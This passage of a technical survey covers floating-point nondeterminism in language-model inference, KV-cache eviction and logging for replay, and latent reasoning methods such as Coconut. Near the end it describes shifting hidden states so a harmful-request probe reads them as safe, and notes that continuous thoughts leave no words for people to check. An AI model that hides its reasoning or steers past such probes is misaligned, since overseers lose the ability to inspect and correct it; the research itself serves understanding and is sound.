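The directional condition number is the ratio of how far the final hidden state moves to how far the input moved. Computed from Llama's Jacobian for the prompt "The capital of France is", this ratio is 615 in the most sensitive direction and almost zero in the least sensitive one.

The measured ratio followed this pattern for a large shift of $\varepsilon=0.1$, which the paper calls the signal-dominated regime. In the chaotic regime, at $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, the direction hardly mattered because rounding errors outweighed the effect of the shift, and the ratio could exceed a million. In the constant regime, even smaller shifts were rounded away and left the output identical to the last bit. The largest shift with no effect averaged about $9\times10^{-11}$ and was similar in sensitive and insensitive directions. In one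 plane it varied between $1.8\times10^{-11}$ and $7.0\times10^{-11}$, a factor of about four, which the paper mistakenly calls four orders of magnitude.

A ratio of a million is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from dividing a small jump by a much smaller step. When the researchers increased the shift in tiny steps, most steps changed nothing and a few caused a sudden jump, so the median ratio was zero and the mean was very large. Over a whole series of steps, the final hidden state moved by at most 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the average and minimum gaps between the top two logits agreed to four decimal places.

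The team also removed much of the rounding noise from the measurement by averaging 100 evaluations with tiny random shifts. For the French prompt, this lowered one estimate from above 900 to about 600, close to the 615 from the Jacobian. Averaging gives a better estimate of the model's sensitivity, but it doesn't make the model's ordinary output more repeatable.

### When a near tie flips

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a different token to win. Suppose token $a$ has the highest logit in one run, and the logits $z$ change by $\Delta z$ in another. The second run picks a different token if and only if, for some token $b$,

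$$\Delta z_b-\Delta z_a>z_a-z_b$$

The formula leaves out exact ties, which software resolves by a fixed rule. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect. If "Austin" leads "Dallas" by 0.02, "Dallas" wins when it gains 0.015 and "Austin" loses 0.010, but "Austin" still wins when both gain 0.015.

Near ties are common in bfloat16 because the format is coarse. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this can do to a model that answers the same question greedily on two hardware setups. At the first position where the texts differ, the probabilities were:

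| Next token | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

These figures are consistent with the logit of "know" falling by exactly 0.125 while the others stayed the same. One rounding step turned a lead of almost six percentage points into a tie, and the second run continued with "have".

Other experiments confirm that the gap between the top two logits matters most. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding in several ways that would be equivalent in exact arithmetic, such as padding the prompt or processing four prompts together. The text differed from a reference run's in 296 cases. In every case, the reference run's top two logits were within 0.375 of each other at the first token that differed, although only 11% of all positions had such a small gap.

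Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 with float16, a 16-bit format that keeps about one more decimal digit. The small model TinyLlama wrote different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. In 30 of those 59, the two most likely tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point where the texts diverged. The errors in the hidden states were about as large for the problems where the texts agreed.

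Near ties are also where rounding affects probabilities most. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times in each configuration, with different companion prompts in the batch. The noise in the logits was about the same whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the noise in the probabilities was much larger between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near 0 or 1. The softmax explains the difference. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, then

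$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta=0.125$, a token at 50% moves by about 3.1 percentage points, as "know" did, while one at 99% moves by only 0.12 points.

This noise was similar in size on three types of Nvidia GPU and a Huawei accelerator, and in versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, some models produce less stable text because they have more near ties or longer answers, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. Fu and colleagues found that the noise increased with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches. The results need not conflict, because Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one device, while Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size.

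To study a near tie in more detail, Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for the French prompt until two tokens had almost equal logits, then tested a grid of further shifts $10^{-10}$ apart. The top-ranked token differed between neighbouring points in 15.4 to 16.3% of cases, and the regions where each token ranked first broke up into hundreds of fragments. The model clearly favours one token on the original prompt, so this experiment shows what happens near a tie but not how often ties occur.

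### How the cache carries an error forward

Khan and R tested whether rounding errors in the KV cache affect later tokens. They used speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens using little compute and the model checks them all in one pass. This pass rounds differently from one that processes a single token, and the keys and values it computes are stored in the cache. With four predicted tokens per pass, 61 of 100 prompts produced different text than they did with ordinary decoding.

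Processing a token again on its own whenever the top two logits were close still left 58 of the 100 texts different, because the new calculation read cached entries from the wider passes. Recalculating only where the checking pass had picked a different token from the reference, which a real server couldn't know, left 49 different. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time before recalculating made all 100 texts match, but took 7.2 forward passes per token instead of one. This result supports LLM-42's practice of overwriting cached entries even when the tokens agree.

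Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting how many recent tokens each position could read. They perturbed the prompt slightly and counted the tokens until two greedy runs diverged. When each position could read only itself, the texts never diverged, because nothing carried the perturbation to later positions. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, the first tokens usually stayed the same until the perturbed prompt was out of range, so the texts never diverged. Large windows kept the prompt in range, and the texts diverged after a delay. In an ordinary transformer, an error in the prompt can therefore still make the texts diverge as long as attention can read it.

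### A hidden difference, then a jump

The distance between the hidden states of two runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model typically changed in two phases. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance stayed small or even shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. The initial perturbation was a deliberate change to the prompt's input vectors, with a total size of about 0.0004, chosen to stand out from rounding noise. Khan and R found a similar delay with real rounding differences. When the server checked four guessed tokens at a time, the texts that changed first differed after a median of 62 tokens.

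Physicists describe how quickly nearby paths separate by the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$:

$$d(t)\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial distance and $t$ counts generated tokens. If $\lambda=0.1$, the distance grows by about 10% per token and doubles every seven tokens. If $\lambda$ is negative, the paths approach each other. Jaca and colleagues found that this kind of curve fitted badly, because $\lambda$ was negative before the first different token and strongly positive when it appeared. They conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of $\lambda$, and recommend measuring the time until the first different token instead.

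A small error is more likely to coincide with a near tie in a longer answer. In Khan and R's test, 32% of the texts had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128. About 0.7% of the texts that still matched changed with each further token. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand would still match after 1,000 tokens, and reasoning models often write many thousands. Du and colleagues found that near ties occurred 1.7 times as often in models trained to reason as in ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size.

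### From different words to different answers

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation across these configurations on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. For length, they calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged across problems.

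| Model and measure | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| The same, length of answer | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| The same, length of answer | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The first model is trained to reason and could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the second was limited to 2,048. In bfloat16, all of the reasoning model's answers differed between configurations, diverging after 46 tokens on average. On A100 GPUs alone, it solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems depending on the setup, so two laboratories could honestly report 37% and 53% for the same model.

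Scores were much more stable on MATH500, a larger benchmark of 500 problems. The same model's texts differed for 99.6% of the problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues point out that many changes of wording, such as "the" instead of "that", don't affect the answer. A near tie between two words therefore doesn't always lead to a different line of reasoning. When the outcome does change, gains and losses can cancel out, as they did in Verma's test of prefix caching. Du and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K problems. The model solved nine only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16, so 19 results changed, but accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16. With Llama 3.2 3B, a more accurate model, only 2% of results changed.

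Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7. With 16 answers per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in bfloat16 and 1.2 in float32. They argue that bfloat16 may need more runs for the same confidence, but their data don't establish this. Each average covers 480 answers, so its standard error from chance alone can be as high as 2.3 points. With 64 answers per problem, the scores varied more in float32 than in bfloat16.

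### Computing with more digits

For single greedy runs, Yuan and colleagues recommend float32. For values between 16 and 32, its steps are 65,536 times finer than those of bfloat16, so rounding can change the outcome of far fewer near ties. But float32 takes twice as much memory and time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 one matrix at a time, just before each multiplication. All the arithmetic is then done in float32, but memory use is 34% lower than with full float32. In six configurations on A100 GPUs, the reasoning model scored 43.3% on AIME every time with LayerCast, the same as with float32. The model averaged about 54% with sampling, so this repeatable score isn't typical of it.

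LayerCast reduces the effect of adding numbers in a different order but, unlike batch-invariant kernels, doesn't fix the order, so some differences remain. The paper calls float32 "near-perfect", which describes its scores more accurately than its texts. Even with full float32, the texts of the two reasoning models varied on about 6% of MATH500 problems, according to the paper's detailed results (its main text gives 2.2% for one of the models), and on 24% and 30% of the hardest coding problems.

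Du and colleagues recalculated the logits from the final hidden state in float32 only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other. This raised the share of TinyLlama texts that were identical in bfloat16 and float16 from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating the logits for every token gave only 60%, because it also altered steps that had been safe. The method stopped helping with batches of eight, where most of the error came from earlier layers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead considers fine-tuning the model to widen the gaps between competing tokens.

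### Whether "chaos" is the right word

A chaotic system is deterministic and stays within bounds, but arbitrarily small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. The final hidden states of a language model also stay within bounds, and two runs can end up far apart. Jaca and colleagues add evidence from recurrence plots, which show when a system returns close to an earlier state. In the last layer, the hidden states followed their earlier paths for short stretches and then departed from them, as in well-known chaotic systems.

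The definition of chaos fits less well at small scales. The smallest shifts that Islam and colleagues tested didn't grow, because rounding erased them. In Jaca and colleagues' experiment, the hidden states often moved closer together until the decoder picked a different token. A small difference can change the token without chaos if it crosses a sharp threshold. Jaca and colleagues' recurrence plots and exponents also come from one small model. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical instability explains a large share of failures in systems where several models work together, but they didn't test any such system.

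"Sensitive at near ties" describes the evidence better than "chaotic". It is also more practical, because a server can use the logits to detect where a text is at risk. Khan and R set a warning threshold of 0.375 for the logit gap using 42 prompts, then tested it on 138 others, including some of a different kind. All 309 tokens that flipped had a gap at or below the threshold. However, at 99 of 17,178 positions the noise was large enough that it could have overturned a gap above the threshold, so the threshold is a good warning sign but can't guarantee that tokens with wider gaps won't flip.

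## What the KV cache carries, and what happens when it is altered

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry out the attention calculation in parallel with different learned matrices. The server stores a key and a value for every token in each head, although many models save memory by letting several heads share them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each. Every key or value is a vector of 128 numbers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* gives the size of the cache as

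$$\text{bytes per token}=2\,L\,n_{\text{kv}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,b$$

where the 2 counts keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{kv}}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of each vector and $b$ the number of bytes per number. In a 16-bit format, Llama 3.1 8B needs $2\times32\times8\times128\times2=131{,}072$ bytes per token. A text of 32,768 tokens takes up 4.3 GB. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BeaconKV*, give the example of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which needs more than 77 GB for 16 texts of about that length, almost the whole memory of a large GPU. Servers therefore have a strong reason to shrink the cache.

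### Nothing new, but results the text doesn't state

A server can rebuild an unaltered KV cache from the tokens, so the cache isn't an independent memory. Each layer multiplies hidden states by learned matrices to get keys and values, and rotates the keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* proves that repeating these steps gives identical bits if the operations stay in the same order. It proposes replacing the cache with one stored hidden state per token, which for Gemma 3 4B would take 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. That comparison is too favourable because each layer computes its keys and values from a different hidden state. Storing only one means running the later layers again, while storing one for each of the 34 layers would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache.

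But the cache can hold intermediate results that never appear in the text. In the Dallas prompt, for example, the model may be able to retrieve Texas from the cached entries when it processes later tokens, without working it out again.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The server then deletes the block's cache entries, so later tokens can attend to the summary but not the block. But the model computed the summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers recomputed them from the same summary text without the block, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell by 15 percentage points.

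Some of the drop could instead come from the model having learned to work with entries computed with the block present, since it may handle others badly. However, the team also trained probes on the summaries' cache entries and recovered information from the block that the summaries didn't mention. The cache is still a function of the tokens, including the deleted ones.

### Judging answers and difficulty from the cache

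Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, use the cache to estimate whether an answer is correct. They average each token's cached values over the layers to get one vector $e_t$, then measure the distance and the angle $\theta_t$ between the vectors of neighbouring tokens:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\alpha\,\lVert e_{t+1}-e_t\rVert+\beta\,\theta_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (guessing would give 50).

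| Basis of the score | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, TheoremQA | Qwen2 7B, MATH | Qwen2 7B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probabilities | 59.2 | 45.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Hidden states | 72.5 | 63.1 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Cached values | 64.4 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 88.9 |

The cached values did better than hidden states in three of the four cases, but the hidden-state figures come from an earlier paper, which used the older Llama 3 8B for the first two columns. The token probabilities for Qwen2 are a poor baseline because their result of 4.9 means that wrong answers nearly always scored higher than correct ones. Reversing the score would give 95.1, which is better than the result from the cached values.

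Xing and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate a question's difficulty from its cached keys and values. If the estimate is high, the software inserts a marker that makes the model reason step by step. With Qwen3-8B on MATH500, full reasoning solved 61.0% of problems using an average of 4,150 tokens. Updating the estimate during the answer reduced the average to 727 tokens and accuracy to 57.8%. But answering every question in fast mode gave 56.8% with 616 tokens, so switching gained little. Deciding once at the start kept accuracy at 60.4% but saved less than 5% of the tokens.

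A separate test in the same paper is less reliable. The accuracies for cached vectors and hidden states are identical to four decimal places on four text classification tasks, which suggests a copying error.

### Eviction, quantization and reuse

Servers can alter the cache in several ways that leave the visible transcript unchanged. Eviction permanently deletes some entries once the cache reaches a set size, called the budget. For a given query, the attention weights of the surviving entries then grow so that they again sum to one:

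$$w'_{t,s}=\frac{w_{t,s}}{1-m}$$

where $m$ is the total weight that the deleted entries would have received. If $m$ is 0.01, the other weights grow by 1%. If it is 0.6, they become two and a half times as large. The server has to choose what to delete before it knows what later queries will look for.

Quantization keeps every entry but stores its numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the cache of Llama 3.1 8B shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and each number can take only 16 values. If these are spread evenly from −4 to 4, both 1.1 and 1.3 become 1.33. Such errors are much larger than ordinary rounding errors, but they are repeatable, since the same numbers round the same way each time.

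Servers can also reuse entries from earlier requests. In prefix caching, two prompts begin with the same tokens, so the reused entries differ from new ones only by rounding errors. Reusing entries elsewhere in a prompt causes larger differences. *AgentKVShift* (2026) considers systems that retrieve stored passages and insert them into a new context. A passage's tokens stay the same, but the model would now compute different hidden states for them because different text comes first. For example, if the server had processed "The state's capital is large" on its own, the stored entries would contain nothing about Texas, even if the new prompt mentioned Dallas just before that sentence.

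*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) points out that after a passage is deleted, the cache entries that follow it may still encode it. If a user asks a service to remove personal data, the data could therefore be gone from the transcript but still reflected in the cache. In an ordinary transformer, exact removal requires recomputing every cache entry after the passage. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes an architecture that encodes each block of text independently and combines the blocks only when generating. Removing a block then leaves exactly the state that would exist if the model had never encoded it.

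### Losing the prompt and losing the reasoning

Eviction can do severe damage to reasoning. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, tested it on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and eight benchmarks, with greedy decoding and budgets of 128 to 512 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 70% of GSM8K problems with a full cache. With a budget of 128 tokens, it solved:

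- 72% with the team's version of SnapKV, which keeps the entries that recent tokens attend to most
- 37% with H2O, which adds up the attention that each entry has received over time
- 6% with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones
- 5% with R-KV, which also considers how similar the keys are to one another

Eviction sometimes made the answers longer. With KNorm, a method that selects entries by the size of their keys, this model's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 2,001 tokens instead of 1,727. In one example, the model kept repeating its reasoning and never gave an answer.

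These accuracies also reflect a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Under that limit, the same model scored 46% on MATH500 even with a full cache. Kim and colleagues measured 87% for it with an evicted cache of at most 1,024 tokens, but they allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for many of the differences between methods. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning on six tasks in mathematics, science and programming. Their method keeps the whole prompt and deletes entries from the reasoning at random, separately in each head. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The budgets were 1,024 and 2,048 entries per head, about a quarter of a typical reasoning trace.

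| What the server keeps | MATH500, prompt unprotected | MATH500, prompt kept | GPQA-Diamond, prompt unprotected | GPQA-Diamond, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| Random entries | 45.9% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 53.0% |
| SnapKV's choice | 70.3% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| R-KV's choice | 81.0% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% |

With a full cache, the model scored 93.9% and 56.2%. Accuracy therefore collapses when the prompt is lost, while random cuts to the reasoning lower the scores by 6.5 and 3.2 percentage points. SnapKV did badly here when nothing protected the prompt, but it was the best method in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different versions of SnapKV, different budgets and different answer lengths, so their rankings aren't directly comparable.

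The reasoning survives random cuts partly because models repeat the results they are still using, and partly because different heads keep separate copies of them. In a test of the heads, a statement such as "Let zq = 4729" was inserted into Qwen3-4B's reasoning, and 1,536 tokens later the model had to give the value. When only one of the eight key-value heads kept the statement, the model succeeded in at most 3% of trials. It succeeded in 60% with the best two heads, 83% with the best three, and 99% with all eight.

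A fact that appears only once in the reasoning has no such protection. If each eviction keeps 1,024 of 1,088 entries at random, an entry has a 94% chance of surviving one eviction but only a 3% chance of surviving 57. When Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 evictions, the model never recalled it with random deletion but recalled it in 84% of trials with R-KV, probably because R-KV tends to keep entries unlike the rest. With TriAttention, the strongest competitor on the ordinary tasks, the model recalled it in only 2% of trials.

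Kim and colleagues show why it is hard to predict which earlier tokens a model will need. They examined one attention head while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved a competition problem. Most tokens between positions 1,066 and 1,092 attended to the previous 200 or so. But tokens 1,068 and 1,090 attended mainly to positions 100 to 450, which contained the conditions of the problem and the plan for solving it. Similar jumps occurred in many heads and layers at irregular moments.

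The queries behind these jumps fall into a few groups of similar queries, so past ones can indicate which old entries the model may need again, even though the timing is unpredictable. BeaconKV uses 16 dissimilar past queries and the 16 most recent ones to decide which entries to keep. RPC, a competing method, uses only recent queries. BeaconKV was tested on two distilled DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models. With a full cache, Qwen3-4B scored 54.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

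| Maximum budget | BeaconKV | RPC |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 51.1% | 44.8% |
| 1,024 tokens | 42.2% | 29.9% |

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' claim that choosing entries carefully adds almost nothing once the prompt is protected. Neither team tested the other's method, and BeaconKV's largest gains came at small cache budgets. Wang and colleagues did find that random deletion did about as well as TriAttention when the cache was a sixteenth of its full size, but TriAttention selects entries differently from BeaconKV. Settling the question would require a direct comparison at equal budgets with the same prompt protection.

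### What a log must contain to replay a run

If a server compressed the KV cache during a run, the text alone isn't enough to reproduce the run's computation. Suppose the server evicted the entries for "Texas" after 1,024 tokens. If someone later feeds the whole transcript through the same model with a full cache, positions after the eviction can attend to "Texas", which they couldn't do in the original run. The hidden states and next-token probabilities at those positions will then differ from the original ones. Resampling experiments that continue a saved text have the same problem, as do checks such as DiFR that compare a provider's tokens with a reference model. Both would have to reproduce the evictions at the same points.

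Eviction also adds new sources of variation between runs. A method that ranks entries by a score has near ties of its own, where a rounding error can decide which entry the server deletes. Random Attention draws new random numbers at every eviction, so even greedy decoding won't repeat unless the server also fixes that seed. A complete log would contain:

| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
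| Tokens | Every token the model processed, in order, including system prompts and passages that the server later deleted |
| Model and arithmetic | Exact weights, type and number of GPUs, kernels and software versions |
| Sampling | Temperature, any other limits on token choice, and the seed |
| Quantization | Bits per number, and how the software groups and scales the numbers |
| Eviction | Method, budget, timing, protected tokens, calibration data and any random seed |
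| Reuse | Which entries came from earlier requests, their original context and positions, and which ones the server recomputed |
| Edits | The time and content of each change, including deleted passages and any steering vectors added to the cache |

Knowing the name of an eviction method isn't enough to reproduce a result, because small settings differ between implementations. For example, Kim and colleagues always kept the latest eight tokens in their tests of R-KV and the latest 32 in their tests of the other methods.

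It is safer to record which entries the server deleted. Llama 3.1 8B has 256 key-value heads across all its layers, and the server can delete each head's entry for a given token only once. Two bytes per head are enough to record when this happened, or 512 bytes per token. Saving the keys and values themselves would take 256 times as much space. A replay can then use the record to remove the same entries at the same moments, so a near tie in the eviction scores can no longer change the result.

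## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning models pass a vector instead of a word from each step to the next. This removes a source of variation, but it also leaves no words for a person to check.

### Three ways to skip the word

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, changes only what enters the next forward pass. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, feed the final hidden state $h_t$ straight back into the network. They do not convert it to a token $x_{t+1}$ and look up that token's vector $e(x_{t+1})$:

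$$\text{written step: }\ \text{input}_{t+1}=e(x_{t+1})\qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: }\ \text{input}_{t+1}=h_t$$

They call each of these vectors a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model to this mode, and a second marker switches it back to words. For the Dallas question, the model could produce two thoughts and then write "Austin". The team usually fixed the number of thoughts in advance, although using a small classifier to detect when to stop worked about as well.

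Recurrent-depth models repeat some of their layers before they produce a token. In the general scheme that Zhu and colleagues describe, the first layers run once, a middle block $B$ runs several times, and the last layers run once. If $u$ is the output of the first layers, each repetition computes

$$h^{(i+1)}=B\big(h^{(i)},u\big)$$

A model with two first layers, a block of four layers repeated eight times, and two last layers performs 36 layers of computation with eight layers of weights. If the model identified Texas too late in one repetition to look up its capital, the same layers could do so in the next. Some designs fix the number of repetitions, while others stop when the hidden state hardly changes. In designs that stop this way, a rounding error could add or remove a repetition, but this should make little difference because the state has almost settled.

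Soft thinking keeps the vocabulary but doesn't choose a single word from it. As *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains, the next input is a mixture of the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{input}_{t+1}=\sum_i p_i\,e(i)$$

If "Texas" has a probability of 0.7 and "Oklahoma" 0.3, the next pass receives 70% of the vector for "Texas" plus 30% of the vector for "Oklahoma". Zhu and colleagues describe a related design that repeats this kind of mixing several times for every token it predicts.

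Coconut and recurrent depth sample no tokens between steps, so random draws can't send this part of the reasoning down different paths, and the temperature has no effect until the model starts to write its answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the model as producing its thoughts deterministically. But a person can no longer see that the model wrote "Oklahoma" and replace it with "Texas". Basic soft thinking also needs no random draw, and its weights still refer to real words, although a mixture of words is harder to check than a sentence.

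Rounding errors should also affect continuous reasoning differently. In written reasoning, a small error disappears from the next input if the model still picks the same token, and causes a jump if it picks another. A continuous thought carries the error directly into the next input. This avoids jumps when two tokens are nearly tied, but no token resets the input to exactly the same value in two runs that round differently. Hao and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement between machines, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger.

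To replay such a run from the middle, the log must include the thought vectors as well as the tokens. A vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 5,120 bytes, so six thoughts take only about 31 KB. Saving the vectors makes the run easier to repeat, but its reasoning remains just as hard to read.

### How much a vector can hold

Zhu and colleagues compare those 5,120 bytes, or 40,960 bits, with about 15 bits for a token, a ratio of about 2,700. A model may use little of this capacity, since most directions in the vector may have little effect on later layers and rounding noise may fill some of the last digits.

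Like the KV cache, continuous thoughts produced without random sampling add no information to the prompt. They can help only by making the results of earlier passes available to later ones. To find out whether they help, researchers have to change or remove them and check whether the answer changes.

### Gains that may come from the training

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages. The model first learned from written chains of reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two thoughts, and in later stages replaced further steps until none remained. The training signal depended only on how well the model predicted the text after the thoughts, so, as the team points out, it did not push a thought to encode the step it replaced.

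They tested the model on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a network of made-up categories ("Every yumpus is a rempus"), and the model has to work out which category something belongs to. Many routes through the network are dead ends.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out the steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained only on questions and answers | 16.5% | 76.7% |
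| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training, but no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

The ProsQA result attracted attention because Coconut did much better than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that a thought can represent several routes at once, as in a breadth-first search, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to words after the first thought, and it gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. When it switched after two thoughts, it gave the highest probability, 0.87, to "rorpus", on a different branch.

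The last row of the table makes this explanation doubtful. A model with the same staged training but no thoughts scored 95.5%, so the training accounts for nearly all of the gain on ProsQA. The thoughts seem to contribute more on GSM8K, where removing them lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and with CODI, another latent method, using six thoughts per question. They then interrupted the thoughts early and forced the models to answer. On ProsQA and on ProntoQA, a simpler set of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their thoughts to reach the answer they gave with all six. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98% of those steps.

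The researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent thoughts, so all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent mode was exactly as accurate as its immediate mode, and CODI's was within 0.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the search explanation for these models, though they could still do some kind of search while reading the prompt.

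The results on arithmetic were less clear. On GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8K whose written steps are equations, models trained only for latent reasoning did need some of their latent thoughts. But in the models with three modes, latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than immediate answers. We can't tell from these differences whether the shared training improved the immediate answers or weakened the latent ones. Written steps scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent thoughts.

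### Changing and swapping the thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about Coconut. They trained each of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA twice, once with written steps and once with five latent thoughts. Then they gave the models MMLU questions and made each model continue from the written steps or latent thoughts of a different question.

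| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed | Latent thoughts: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

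Using thoughts from the wrong question changed 8 to 23% of the answers but hardly affected accuracy. The thoughts evidently contained little that the models needed to answer correctly.

In a second test, the team trained a linear probe to separate harmful from safe requests in the hidden states, then shifted the states for harmful requests just far enough for the probe to classify them as safe. Shifting the written steps changed the model's response as intended in 50% of cases for Llama 3 and 58% for Llama 2, while shifting the latent thoughts did so in 5% and 0%. The difference was much smaller for Qwen, at 11.9% against 9.6%.

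Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are placeholders and that Coconut only appears to reason. Their swaps support this for the models they tested, but the general claim is weakened by their choice to train on ProntoQA, one of the two tasks for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent thoughts unnecessary. If the models could solve ProntoQA without their latent thoughts, training on it would not have made their answers to other questions depend on those thoughts. Whether a request is harmful is also not an intermediate result that the models would need to store in their five latent thoughts.

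The team also claims that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They used it to train Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions, 75% of which had C as the correct answer. On a balanced test, about 70% of the trained model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for the original model. In a similar experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they added passages to the training questions that hinted at the correct answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when such a passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without one, and almost zero when it pointed to a wrong answer.

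These are severe failures, but almost any training method can teach a model to exploit biased data. All the models compared used Coconut, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning would have done better. On HotpotQA, errors due to the hints rose from 20% to nearly 100% after the first round of training, when latent thoughts first replaced written steps. But by then the model had also trained longer on the biased data, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation for the shortcuts largely speculative.

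### Reading the steps of an arithmetic problem

On arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read the expected steps in the thoughts. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the thoughts of a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, the highest-ranked numbers included 30, then 40, then 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

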